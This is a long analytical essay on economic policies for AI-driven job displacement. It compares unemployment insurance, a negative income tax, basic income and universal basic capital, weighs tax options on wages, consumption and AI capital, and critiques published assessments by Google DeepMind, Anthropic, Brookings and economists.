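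The argument is weakest in its step from economic to political influence. *How to Count AIs* (2026) answers the worry about disempowerment by arguing that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Rich countries already support many people who don't work, as Bruenig points out in his defence of ordinary welfare programmes. Pensioners can't strike, yet politicians are reluctant to cut pensions, because pensioners vote and nearly everyone else expects to draw a pension one day. In a decoupling, people who live on transfers could be a majority of voters.

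This is a strong reply as long as elections still decide policy. But today's pensioners live in countries whose governments need most of the population to work, so their security doesn't show how a government would behave if it needed almost nobody to work. People who lose work to technology also don't always vote for more support. *What is Work For?* (2026) notes that even where the state has compensated people who fall behind, many turn to right-wing populist parties, which often oppose wider welfare transfers. It suggests that part of the explanation may lie in what work gives people besides money. If that is right, cash payments alone may not create a group of voters who will defend them.

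A legislature seems more likely to let a payment fall behind prices and output than to abolish it, because letting it fall behind doesn't require a vote. Tying the payment to output would at least force legislators to vote openly for a cut.

Some proposals try to replace the lost leverage directly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests giving each citizen a unique key to a portion of the country's computing power, which only that person could activate or lease out. Citizens could then withhold computing power as workers now withhold labour. This is close to the "kill switch" at the far end of Trammell and Ho's ordering of ownership schemes. The scheme would have the same weakness as a strike without a union, because people who need the money will lease out their shares whatever others do. The government that issued the keys might also be able to cancel them.

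Giving workers a share of profits is more familiar, but it reduces excess automation only slightly. In the earlier example from Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, seven firms each automate 30 percentage points more of their jobs than would be best for them as a group. If all seven gave workers all their profits, the gap would still be 26 points, because workers don't spend all of that income on the industry's products and each firm's competitors still bear much of the loss its automation causes.

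### What a government can tax when wages shrink

Rich countries get much of their revenue from taxing wages. In the earlier example of decoupling, total wages fall from 60 to 50 while output doubles from 100 to 200. A 30% tax on wages would raise 18 before the change and 15 after it, so revenue from the tax would fall from 18% of output to 7.5%. A government that wanted benefits to keep up with the economy would have to find another source of revenue.

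Raising the tax rate helps only up to a point, since people work less when they keep less of their pay. Korinek and Lockwood derive the most that a wage tax can raise:

maximum revenue / output = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

α is the capital share, so 1 − α is the labour share, and ε measures how much people cut their work when take-home pay falls. The table uses ε = 0.5.

| Labour share | Tax rate that raises the most | Revenue as a share of output |
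|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 25% | 89% | 22% |
| 10% | 95% | 10% |

All American taxes now raise about 25% of output. At a labour share of 25%, even an 89% tax on wages would raise less than current taxes do. The best tax rate on wages rises as the labour share falls, because lost work reduces output less, but there is also less wage income to tax.

A falling labour share needn't mean lower wages, however. *Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that the labour share in twelve industrialized countries is above the level that would maximise wages, so a technology that lowered it somewhat could raise them. The tax problem is serious only if the share falls a long way.

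As wages lose importance, Korinek and Lockwood would turn first to consumption taxes. People pay these taxes whether their money comes from wages, dividends or old savings, so owners of capital pay when they spend. A permanent 25% tax on spending has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages combined with a one-off 20% tax on existing wealth.

A consumption tax also leaves the reward for investing unchanged. Suppose someone can spend $100 today or invest it at 5% and have $265 in 20 years. With a 25% consumption tax, she can buy $80 worth of goods today or $212 worth later, so waiting still multiplies what she can buy by 2.65. If the government instead takes 20% of her investment returns each year, the $100 grows to only $219. She has less reason to invest, and the economy ends up with fewer machines and data centres.

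Consumption taxes take a larger share of poor people's income, because poor people spend more of what they earn. This is the usual objection to them, but paying the revenue out equally more than makes up for the difference. With a 25% tax and a UBI of $12,000, someone who spends $60,000 a year, tax included, pays $12,000 in tax and breaks even. Anyone who spends less comes out ahead. But someone who lives entirely on the UBI can buy only $9,600 worth of goods, so the government would have to pay her $15,000 to give her what $12,000 buys without the tax.

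A sudden increase in the consumption tax would also tax existing savings, including those of retirees who already paid tax on their wages. Avoidance and the cost of collection would limit how high the rate could go. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that a consumption tax replacing all current American taxes would need a rate of about 37.5%. The United States would first have to create a national value-added tax, whereas European governments could raise the rate of one they already collect.

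### Taxes on AI, robots and computing power

Most proposed AI taxes work as taxes on either consumption or investment, and this matters more than what they are called. A tax on a household's chatbot subscription falls on consumption, while a tax on a company's chips or robots, or on the tokens a hospital uses to schedule staff, falls on investment. Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI services only when consumers buy them, and exempt business use, as long as people still do most of the economy's spending.

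Taxing business use can be expensive. In one example from *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, a tax high enough to stop automation protects exposed workers' pay but lowers total consumption by 15% and the capital stock by 39%. A smaller tax could still be worthwhile if it led firms to develop tools that help workers instead of replacing them. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge this benefit, but it disappears once labour is worth very little whatever firms do.

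AI is also hard to define for tax purposes. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) ask whether the electricity used to run a search engine counts as AI use if the results later help train a model. Electricity is easy to measure, and Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. But companies can pass the tax on to customers or move their computing to a place with lower taxes.

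Taxes have one political advantage in the United States. A minority of senators can block most bills, but Congress can pass tax laws by a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation. Faivre and Cen count this in favour of AI taxes. But a later Congress can repeal such a tax the same way, so any payment that depends on it is also easy to end.

Consumption taxes collect very little relative to income if the owners of AI reinvest nearly everything they earn. Someone who earns $100 billion a year from AI and spends $100 million of it would pay $25 million under a 25% consumption tax, or 0.025% of her income. The same problem arises if AI systems control most of the capital and use it to build more AI. Korinek and Lockwood conclude that at that stage the government has to tax AI capital directly, including computing power and robots.

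In the model, setting the tax rate is a harvesting problem, because whatever the government takes this year can't grow for next year. In the simplest version, the best annual tax on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4%. Suppose AI capital worth 100 grows to 120 in a year. A 4% tax takes 4.8 and leaves 115.2 to keep growing. An 11% tax takes 13.2 but leaves only 106.8, and from the fifteenth year the lower rate brings in more each year. But if growth is that fast and people prefer a steadier standard of living to large gains later, the model's best rate rises to about 11%.

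The government could take nearly all rents, which are profits beyond what it takes to get someone to invest. Rents might come from land, radio spectrum, a dataset nobody can copy or a monopoly. In practice, they are hard to distinguish from the reward for a risky investment that happened to succeed.

The harvesting model assumes that a government can still collect tax from whoever controls almost all of the economy's capital. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about lost leverage, this assumption is the most likely to fail. Irwin therefore wants governments to pass token taxes early, while they still have a reason to look after their citizens.

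### Could AI profits pay for a basic income?

Nayebi's estimate of when AI profits alone could pay for a UBI comes down to the condition

Θ × (1 − c) × R ≥ B / Y

Θ is the share of AI profits that the public receives through taxes or ownership, c is the part lost to running costs and oversight, and R is capital's share of national income. B / Y is the cost of the UBI as a share of output, about 11% for the $12,000 payment. In Nayebi's model, R rises as AI becomes more productive, which gives the productivity threshold that AI has to reach.

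Nayebi's threshold of five to six times the productivity of earlier automation is wrong, because the formula reaches it only by letting capital earn more than the whole economy produces. The formula assumes that the public receives 14.5% of profits, roughly what American companies now pay in federal tax, and that about half of the profits go on costs. Even if capital earned all of the country's income, the government would then receive 0.145 × 0.5 = 7.25% of output, well short of 11%.

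In another of Nayebi's cases, AI profits could fund the UBI. If the public receives a third of AI profits and costs still take half, capital has to earn 66% of national income, leaving 34% for labour. In the model, this happens when AI is about three times as productive as earlier automation. A government that relied on AI profits alone could therefore afford this UBI only after labour's share had fallen that far, and people who lost their jobs earlier would need other support.

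The threshold also depends on competition. A monopoly makes the largest profits, so it allows a UBI at the lowest level of AI capability, while competition passes more of the gains to customers and leaves less to tax. This conflicts with agency, because a government that pays for a UBI out of AI profits has a reason to tolerate a dominant AI company, and people have the least bargaining power over a company with no competitors.

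### Which taxes and transfers would last

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* compares a wider range of policies in a model where production needs both physical capital and thinking, and neither can easily replace the other. Once AI can do all the thinking, software is abundant because anyone who has it can copy it. Chips, robots and other equipment then limit production, and capital's share of income rises towards 100%. The table shows each policy's long-run effect on inequality compared with doing nothing.

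| Policy | Inequality of ownership | Inequality of income |
|---|---|---|
| UBC | Lower | Lower |
| Tax on capital or computing power, paid out as a UBI | Unchanged | Lower |
| Sale of permits to build robots and chips, paid out as a UBI | Unchanged | Lower |
| Tax on land, energy or consumption, paid out as a UBI | Unchanged | Somewhat lower |
| Tax on tokens, paid out as a UBI | Unchanged | Unchanged |

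Token taxes do worst because they fall on software, whose share of income eventually shrinks to almost nothing. They can still reduce inequality for a while, so this doesn't conflict with Korinek and Lockwood's use of them during the transition. A UBI funded by a capital tax can match UBC's effect on income, but only if the payment keeps up with capital income. Capital owners would have good reason to lobby against that.

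The model leaves out market structure and people's preferences, so it shows the direction of each effect but not its size. It also assumes that AI stays under human control. The result for tokens depends on software becoming cheap. A company whose AI model stayed far ahead of its competitors might keep charging a high price for it, and a token tax would then raise money for longer.

The larger practical difficulty is that capital can move. If one country taxes data centres heavily, companies can build the next ones elsewhere, so capital taxes and compulsory contributions to a UBC fund work better when countries coordinate. Without coordination, a country could base each company's contribution on its domestic sales, so that moving its headquarters abroad wouldn't reduce what it owed. Selling permits before construction makes evasion harder but doesn't stop companies from building in a country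 that requires none. Land can't move, but all natural resources together earn less than 5% of income, so a tax on them couldn't replace taxes on wages.

In countries without leading AI companies, residents may become more equal only because foreign owners receive most of the profits and no resident gets much. In that case, lower inequality is a poor sign of success.

### The four policies side by side

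The ratings below are judgements about American versions of each policy, and higher ratings are better. UBI means $12,000 a year for every adult, and UBC means enough capital to pay the same amount.

| | UI | NIT | UBI | UBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice over time and spending | Low: recipients must look for work, and payments end | Medium: no job search, but earnings reduce the payment | High: the payment stays the same whatever people do | Medium: people can spend the dividends but probably can't sell the shares |
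| Bargaining power | Low: it helps people refuse a bad job for a few months but not quit one | Medium: people can quit and still receive the guarantee, unless a partner earns too much | Medium: anyone can quit and keep the payment, but it is small | Medium: owners have votes, but fund managers usually cast them |
| Security | Medium: the basic programme has lasted since the 1930s, but extensions often need new laws | Low: recipients depend on voters who mostly don't receive it | Medium: a cut would hurt everyone, but one law could make it | High: the government would have to tax or seize people's property |
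| Money | High: it costs little while few people claim | Medium: it pays only people with low incomes | Low: it costs $3.2 trillion a year before taxes recover any of it | Low: it needs about $81 trillion of capital |
| Administration | Medium: every state runs it, many of them badly | Low: it needs up-to-date income records that don't exist yet | Medium: it needs only a reliable list of people and where to pay them | Medium: accounts exist for children but not for adults |
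| Political support | High: it is familiar, and recipients have worked for it | Medium: Congress likes tax credits for workers but rejected a guaranteed income | Low: no country has adopted a permanent one | Medium: the idea has backers in both parties, who disagree about who should pay |

Several ratings would change in a decoupling. UI would lose its funding advantage because it relies on a payroll tax. An NIT would become more secure once most voters received it, if their votes still counted.

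### Real conflicts and avoidable ones

The two goals conflict when a government has to choose between paying people now and building up capital for them. If it raises $500 billion a year and pays it out immediately, each of 270 million adults gets about $1,850 a year. If it instead invests the same amount each year for 20 years at 5% after inflation, the fund reaches $16.5 trillion and can then pay each adult about $2,450 a year with no further contributions. This permanent income is larger and more secure, but a clerk who loses her job at 45, when the fund starts, gets nothing from it until she is 65.

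Korinek and Lockwood see UBC and public funds as insurance to arrange before wages decline. That strengthens the case for starting early, but people would still have to wait for the returns. A government that invests too much of its revenue may leave people without support in the years when they lose their jobs.

Letting people sell their shares gives them more freedom now but can leave them less secure later. Index-linked payments that a legislature can't easily cut involve a similar trade-off, because the legislature can't easily redirect the money in an emergency either.

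Other conflicts come from poor design. The monthly wage reporting that an NIT needs would also speed up UI payments, so displaced workers would have less reason to take the first bad job offer. The reporting would cost far less than any of the payments it made possible.

UI could also give people more choice at little extra cost. Suppose a company has to cut 40 of its 100 jobs, and 25 of its employees would be glad to leave if they had an income for a few months. If they could volunteer to leave and still receive UI, only 15 people would lose their jobs against their will. The number of claims would be the same, although the cost could rise if the volunteers were better paid or took longer to find work. The state would have to check that the company was really cutting the jobs, because otherwise employers could use the fund to pay for ordinary resignations.

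## How published assessments rank the policies in each scenario

Several groups have compared policies for job loss from AI but disagree about which should come first. Google DeepMind's *Economic Policy for AGI* recommends a strategy based on a negative income tax (NIT). Most economists in a 2026 survey support retraining, while fewer than two in five support a universal basic income (UBI). Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, would start with capital accounts and wage insurance. These groups considered different lists of policies and different amounts of job loss, so they may disagree less than it appears.

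### A strategy built on a negative income tax

The Google DeepMind paper assesses 24 policies on jobs, welfare and tax in scenarios ranging from mild shocks to an economy that no longer needs human labour. It recommends a phased "least regret" strategy with a negative income tax (NIT) as its anchor, alongside targeted industrial policy (support for particular industries).

Combining an NIT with industrial policy makes sense because an NIT replaces some lost income but creates no jobs. Industrial policy can create jobs if the government picks industries that will keep needing workers. Those industries are hard to predict, as Geoffrey Hinton's mistaken forecast about radiologists shows.

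Phasing is sensible too, because the United States doesn't yet have the up-to-date income records that an NIT needs. But a government must then decide when each phase should begin. In the earlier example with invented scores, a staged policy did better than an immediate NIT only if the trigger fired in time.

*Economic Policy for AGI*, an essay by Google DeepMind economists Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas, evaluates eleven policies on four criteria: agency and democratic empowerment, welfare and resilience, durability across scenarios, and feasibility and implementation. Durability is closest to least regret. The other three affect what counts as a good result, so the ranking depends on how much weight each criterion gets.

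Suppose, hypothetically, that unemployment insurance (UI) scores 30 for agency and 90 for feasibility, while a negative income tax (NIT) scores 60 for agency and 50 for feasibility. With equal weights, UI averages 60 and the NIT 55. If agency counts double, the NIT averages 57 and UI 50. Two people who agree on all four scores could therefore recommend different policies because they weight the criteria differently.

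Under a strict minimax-regret rule, cutting a list from 24 policies to 11 can change which policy ranks first, even if no score changes. This is less of a problem if "least regret" has its looser, everyday meaning.

### What AI agents can contribute to a ranking

The paper uses an automated, multi-agent evaluation. In this kind of evaluation, several AI systems generally work on the same assessment, for example by scoring the policies separately or criticising one another's scores.

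Scoring 24 policies on four criteria at five levels of disruption would take 480 judgements, and few human experts would agree to make them more than once. AI agents can repeat the scoring with different weights, with the policies in a different order, or without the most extreme scenario. If the negative income tax came first every time, readers would know that the result didn't depend on one questionable choice.

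However, asking more agents doesn't necessarily make the answer more accurate. Suppose 20 agents score a policy and each is typically wrong by 10 points. If their errors are unrelated, the average is typically wrong by only

10 / √20 ≈ 2.2 points

But agents that run on the same model have learned from the same text and are likely to make some of the same mistakes. If half of the variance in their errors is common to all of them, the typical error of the average is

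√(50 + 50/20) ≈ 7.2 points

With a thousand agents, the error is still 7.1. Errors of this size can change the ranking. In the earlier table of invented scores, correcting a 10-point overestimate of the NIT's score in a decoupling would eliminate its lead over universal basic capital (UBC).

The agents may share a bias in favour of the NIT itself. Economists have written about it for more than sixty years, often approvingly, and a model trained on their work could repeat their opinion without any new reason for it. Language models can also be swayed by things unrelated to quality. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that models acting as judges tended to prefer longer answers and could change their verdict when the answers were reordered. The best model they tested still agreed with human judges about as often as the humans agreed with each other, and newer models may be less biased.

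AI agents have the same evidence as everyone else. No country has run a permanent NIT while jobs were scarce, so there is no record of how voters would treat one. A ranking by AI agents is best understood as systematic expert judgement. It can show what follows from a set of assumptions and reveal gaps in an argument, but it can't provide evidence of how people and governments would behave.

Researchers could test the method by asking agents to predict the unpublished results of policy trials. If the agents correctly predicted who would return to work and how much people would earn, researchers could have more confidence in their scores for untried policies. But predicting the results of small pilots correctly wouldn't prove that the agents could predict the effects of a decoupling.

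### The authors' employer

Jacobs and Imas work for a company that stands to profit from automation. The DeepMind Institute published their essay. It launched in September 2026 under three directors who all hold senior positions at Google or Google DeepMind, according to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026). The institute describes its essays as conversation starters, not Google's official view. Imas is also a professor of economics at the University of Chicago, according to the podcaster Patel.

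An NIT isn't an especially self-serving choice for an AI company. In a decoupling, most of the money would have to come from owners of capital, including Google's shareholders, and Friedman recommended the policy decades before Google existed. An AI company might still like an NIT because it would make rapid automation more acceptable while leaving most of the cost to ordinary taxpayers.

A conflict of interest seems more likely to affect how a company's researchers treat taxes on AI, or whether they consider slowing its adoption. People outside the industry should check those parts of the ranking most carefully.

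### What economists and the public support

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey of five groups: academic economists, employees of frontier AI companies, AI policy researchers at American think tanks, forecasters with a record of exceptional accuracy, and the general public. The economists included faculty at the top 100 economics departments and people who publish or speak about AI.

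Respondents made forecasts for the American economy in 2030 and 2050. They also made forecasts for three levels of AI progress by 2030, which Karger and colleagues described with examples.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI does half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person a day | AI does almost all freelance jobs that take five days | AI is better than any freelance software engineer |
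| Research | AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Automated labs make rapid advances in solar cells | AI does years of research in months or days |
| Robots | Robots unload dishwashers in some homes | Robots do the dishes as fast as people | Robots can help in any home or factory |

An ability counted in the scenarios only if AI was as cheap and reliable at it as people are today. Karger and colleagues reminded respondents that the scenarios describe what AI can do, and that regulation, social norms or technical difficulties could delay its use.

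The average economist gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress. Yet the median respondent in every group expected the economy to grow by only 2.5% a year, somewhat above the usual forecasts of 1.7% to 2.0%. They also expected small declines in labour force participation, in line with an ageing population.

Even if AI progresses rapidly, the economists' median forecasts fall well short of a decoupling. In these forecasts, output grows 3.5% a year, doubling in 20 years instead of the 28 it would take at 2.5%. By 2050, labor force participation falls from 62% to 55%, and the richest tenth of households hold 80% of all wealth. Experts attribute about half of the fall in participation to AI, or around 10 million lost jobs. That would be a serious loss, but most adults would still be working or looking for work.

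Forecasts of the economy vary much more when they assume rapid AI progress than when they assume no particular pace. Karger and colleagues find that experts disagree about the economy in 2050 mainly because they expect different effects from highly capable AI, and less because they disagree about how soon it will arrive.

Two economists can agree on the chance of rapid AI progress and still favor different policies. Suppose both put it at 20%, but one expects rapid progress to cause a decoupling in 5% of cases and the other in 75%. Their overall estimates for a decoupling are then 1% and 15%. With the invented scores used earlier and a 20% chance of the moderate scenario, unemployment insurance has the lowest average regret for the first economist, and a negative income tax has the lowest for the second. This makes the policy dispute harder to settle, because a breakthrough in AI might leave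 the disagreement unchanged. Evidence about wages and hiring would do more to resolve it.

Karger and colleagues also asked about six policies. Among economists, 71.8% support retraining focused on AI, 37.4% support a UBI and 13.7% support a job guarantee. The public supports both targeted help and broader measures, including a UBI and a job guarantee.

Neither an NIT nor UBC was among the six policies, so the survey doesn't show whether economists would prefer either of them to retraining. An economist who wants a guaranteed minimum income but dislikes the gross cost of a UBI could not choose an NIT, which looks cheaper. Economists could support more than one policy. Since 71.8% supported retraining and 37.4% supported a UBI, at least 9% must have supported both.

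Respondents predicted how each policy would affect economic growth and labour force participation. These are reasonable measures for judging retraining, but they miss much of the purpose of a guaranteed income. If a UBI allowed a man to leave his job and care for his dying wife, participation would fall even though the policy had helped the couple.

The popularity of retraining is not evidence that it works. Mathematica's 2017 evaluation of federal programmes found that funding for training did little to raise the earnings of adults and displaced workers in the first 30 months. But Lawrence Katz and colleagues found in 2022 that some programmes that screen applicants and train them for particular industries raised earnings by 14% to 39% in the year after training. The success of these programmes depends on finding industries that are hiring, so they would be hardest to expand when the most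 people needed them.

### Which policies suit which budgets

Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, examine AI's effects on the federal budget over 30 years in four scenarios. They don't assign probabilities to the scenarios because they think doing so would be exceedingly difficult. The table lists the main policies each scenario adds to the discussion.

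| Scenario | Extra productivity growth | Fall in number of workers | Who gets the extra income | Possible responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points a year | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | Keep taxes and spending in line with output |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 points a year | None | The richest fifth | Expand means-tested benefits or cheap public services |
| Jobs disappear and new ones emerge | 0.5 points a year | 2% | The richest fifth | Expand UI, start wage insurance, improve training |
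| Capital wins | 1 point a year | 6% | Capital owners in the richest fifth | Change how the government taxes capital or who owns it |

Dynan and colleagues conclude that policies that are robust across scenarios would be especially valuable. The options they discuss for the first two scenarios also apply to the third, so keeping benefits in line with output is useful in more scenarios than wage insurance, which only matters once people lose jobs. But a policy that is useful in more scenarios isn't necessarily the best protection, since higher benefits for pensioners don't help a laid-off clerk.

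Budget estimates by Dynan and colleagues also cast doubt on whether the gains from AI will pay for policies to address job loss. The Congressional Budget Office expects federal debt to rise from 101% of output in 2026 to 175% after 30 years. Dynan and colleagues estimate that the debt will be 39 percentage points lower if everyone gains from AI. Only 2 of those points come from higher revenue as a share of output, while 30 come from spending that grows more slowly than the economy.

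Faster productivity growth improves the debt partly because Social Security, the American public pension, raises existing retirees' payments in line with prices, not wages. Retirees therefore fall behind workers. If Congress let pensions and other programmes keep pace, much of the improvement in the debt would disappear. Spending the money on new support would also leave less to reduce the debt.

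The debt falls further, by 49 points, when inequality rises, because the richest fifth pay a larger share of their income in tax. After 30 years, output is about 16% higher than it would otherwise have been. Taxing all of that extra income at the richest fifth's average federal rate of 25.9% would raise about 3.6% of output. A UBI that began at $12,000 and grew with the economy would cost about 11% of output before taxes recovered any of it.

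In the third scenario, AI keeps about 3 million people out of work at any given time. That is more than the 1.5 to 2 million American manufacturing jobs lost to Chinese imports between 2000 and 2007, though the AI losses would be less geographically concentrated. Dynan and colleagues cite research showing that employment later recovered in most of the areas hit by those imports. Almost all of the recovery came from new people entering the local labour market rather than from displaced workers finding jobs again.

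A region's employment rate can return to normal while the people who lost their jobs are still out of work. Unemployment insurance extensions that stop when that rate recovers would end too soon for these workers.

The case for more generous UI also depends on how scarce jobs are. Dynan and colleagues cite work by Camille Landais, Pascal Michaillat and Emmanuel Saez showing that benefits should replace more of people's wages when jobs are hard to find. But Marinescu and Daphné Skandalis found that people search harder and accept lower pay as their benefits run out. One compromise is to extend benefits for people who are retraining or taking other steps towards new work. That would help the clerk if she could find a useful course. If not, she might have to attend a useless one to keep her income.

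Even in the scenario in which capital wins, wages remain most people's main income, as in the moderate scenario. Workers get none of the additional income from AI, but their total pay doesn't fall below what it would have been without AI. If labour's share of income starts at 60% and output ends up 35% higher than it would have been, the share drops to about 45%.

The scenario also resembles the survey's forecasts. Dynan and colleagues assume that participation falls by 4 points, and the experts' forecasts for rapid progress imply that AI lowers it by about 3.5 points. Neither assessment therefore tests its policies against an economy in which most people can't earn a living.

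### Matching policies to unemployment

Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) sorts nine groups of policy ideas by how severe the disruption is. The ideas came mostly from outside economists and policy experts, and Anthropic didn't necessarily endorse them.

The list includes training grants for employers, tax breaks for retraining, closing corporate tax loopholes, and faster permits for data centres and power lines for almost any scenario. It adds help modelled on Trade Adjustment Assistance and taxes on computing power or tokens for moderate disruption. For the fastest disruption, it adds sovereign wealth funds, value-added taxes and other new taxes, such as a low-rate tax on business wealth. Unemployment insurance, a negative income tax and a universal basic income don't have their own entries.

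Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning, who outlined the adjustment programme, suggest starting with about $700 million a year, or roughly $230 a year for each of the 3 million people displaced in Dynan and colleagues' third scenario. Mittal and Manning would include a way to expand the programme as displacement grew. The programme's usefulness would depend almost entirely on how quickly it expanded.

In June 2026, the company published its own proposals for the United States. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* summarises them by unemployment rate.

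At roughly 5% unemployment, Anthropic proposes opening existing capital accounts to more people, along with wage insurance, training grants, easier occupational licensing and incentives for firms to keep their workers. At 10%, it prioritises expanding UI, with extra help for particular sectors and for basic needs. If unemployment reaches unprecedented levels, its options include a basic income, sovereign wealth funds and ways of sharing company ownership, though it says it is less certain about what to do in that case. In every scenario, it wants better labour statistics and a UI system that can expand quickly.

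American unemployment reached 10% in October 2009, so the country has experienced the middle scenario's level of unemployment before. Karger and colleagues note that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. If he is right, the United States would soon need the policies for the upper two scenarios, and those policies take the longest to build.

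The unemployment rate is a poor guide to how serious the disruption is. In the scenario where capital wins, Dynan and colleagues assume that unemployment rises by only 2 points, because most people who lose work stop looking for it. If the rate started at 4.5%, it would reach 6.5%, which is closer to Anthropic's mildest scenario than to its middle one. A government that chose its policies by this figure would be offering training grants when 6% of workers had been permanently displaced.

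Anthropic recognises the problem and says governments should also watch participation, underemployment, wages and the labour share. That advice matters more if Imas is right that AI will affect wages before employment, because people could then need an NIT while unemployment was still at 5%.

The company's 2025 list included public stakes in AI only in the most severe scenario, but its 2026 list includes individual capital accounts among the first steps. The 2026 approach is better for building assets, because a fund has to buy its shares early.

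But Anthropic has a financial interest in these policies. It notes that the existing accounts can hold only index funds, not a stake in AI companies, and wants to widen the choice. Anthropic is preparing to list its shares and could benefit from millions of new buyers. Faster permits for data centres would also help it. However, it called for serious study of taxes on computing and tokens, even though they would reduce its revenue and profits.

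Anthropic has also committed $200 million to a fund for research trials and evaluations of economic policies. Trials of wage insurance for office workers could replace some of the guesswork in all these assessments, as long as independent researchers can publish results the company doesn't like.

### Sorting policies by what they do

Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) divides policies into brakes, steers, buffers and shifts. Going by the labels, UI, an NIT and a UBI would all be buffers, because they cushion people against lost income. UBC fits better as a shift, because it changes who owns capital. A tax on automation could be a brake or a steer, depending on whether it slowed AI or encouraged firms to use it differently.

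This kind of framework makes it easier to notice what a plan is missing. For instance, a government that adopted UI, wage insurance and an NIT would have three buffers but no policy to influence how firms automate. That could matter because, in the earlier model by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, better support for displaced workers didn't stop firms from automating too much.

A government that chooses "all of the above" would still face some of the hardest choices. It would have to choose between an NIT and a UBI, because they do nearly the same thing and would compete for the same money. Brookings also notes growing interest in token taxes, public wealth funds and wider share ownership, partly because of the 2026 elections. A token tax could pay for a buffer or a wealth fund, but a government that wanted both would have to split the revenue between them.

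### The recommendations by scenario

The next table shows how the assessments that cover several degrees of disruption correspond to the mild, moderate and decoupling scenarios. The match is approximate, especially for Dynan and colleagues, whose most severe scenario is less severe than a decoupling.

| Assessment | Mild | Moderate | Decoupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Economic Policy for AGI* | Phased strategy with an NIT as its anchor | Same strategy | Same strategy |
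| Dynan and colleagues | Keep spending in line with output; perhaps redistribute more | Expand UI; add wage insurance and training | Change the taxation or ownership of capital |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Training, tax changes and faster permits | Adjustment assistance; taxes on computing or tokens | Sovereign wealth funds and new taxes |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Capital accounts, wage insurance and training | Expanded UI and help for particular sectors | Basic income, wealth funds or shared ownership |

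Karger and colleagues' survey doesn't fit into the table because its support figures aren't tied to a particular scenario. Most respondents expect the economy to stay fairly close to past trends, so the figures probably best reflect what people want in the mild scenario.

The assessments also rest on different kinds of evidence. The survey measures opinion, so it is good evidence of what economists support but much weaker evidence of what would work. Dynan and colleagues estimate the debt with a budget model, but they choose the possible responses by judgement, with help from earlier research. Anthropic, Brookings and Google DeepMind also rely on judgement, although AI agents do much of the work for the Google DeepMind ranking.

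### Where the disagreements come from

The assessments differ on an NIT and retraining largely because they considered different lists of policies. The survey didn't offer economists an NIT as an option, so their support for retraining isn't evidence against the Google DeepMind recommendation. The policies also serve different purposes, since retraining might help the clerk find a job at her old salary, while an NIT would support her if she never did.

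The rankings also differ partly because some groups worry more than others about a decoupling. The Google DeepMind paper includes an economy that doesn't need human labour, in which an NIT would still pay out. Dynan and colleagues don't consider a change that extreme, so they give UI and wage insurance a larger place in their analysis. In the earlier example with invented scores, UI likewise replaced the NIT as the choice once decoupling was removed from the list of scenarios.

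Economists and the public have similar median forecasts about AI, so different expectations can't explain much of their disagreement about a UBI. They may be judging the policy by different criteria, with economists giving more weight to its cost and its effect on work, and the public giving more weight to security. The survey figures can't confirm this, and people might change their minds if a question mentioned the tax they would pay.

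The assessments seem to disagree about capital mostly because they consider different time horizons. Anthropic puts capital accounts in its mildest scenario and ownership-sharing in its most severe one. Dynan and colleagues discuss capital ownership in the scenario where the gains go to owners of capital. A government can follow both approaches by starting the accounts now and expecting little income from them for a long time. It would still have to decide how much to save while people who are losing their jobs need the money.

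The disagreement about when to expand UI is more substantial. Dynan and colleagues consider expanding it when unemployment rises by 1 percentage point, because they look at how long individual workers stay out of work and how much pay they lose. Anthropic makes expansion the priority at 10% unemployment. The earlier expansion seems better, because the national rate makes little difference to whether 26 weeks of benefits are enough for a worker whose occupation has disappeared. Both want to modernise the UI system, which can be justified without a forecast of AI's effects.

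These assessments are also not entirely independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence. Korinek and Marinescu, whose proposals appear throughout this debate, both sit on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. Trammell, who ranked the capital schemes with Ho, is one of the economists behind the survey. These economists may well be right, but a recommendation that appears in three places may have come from the same few people.
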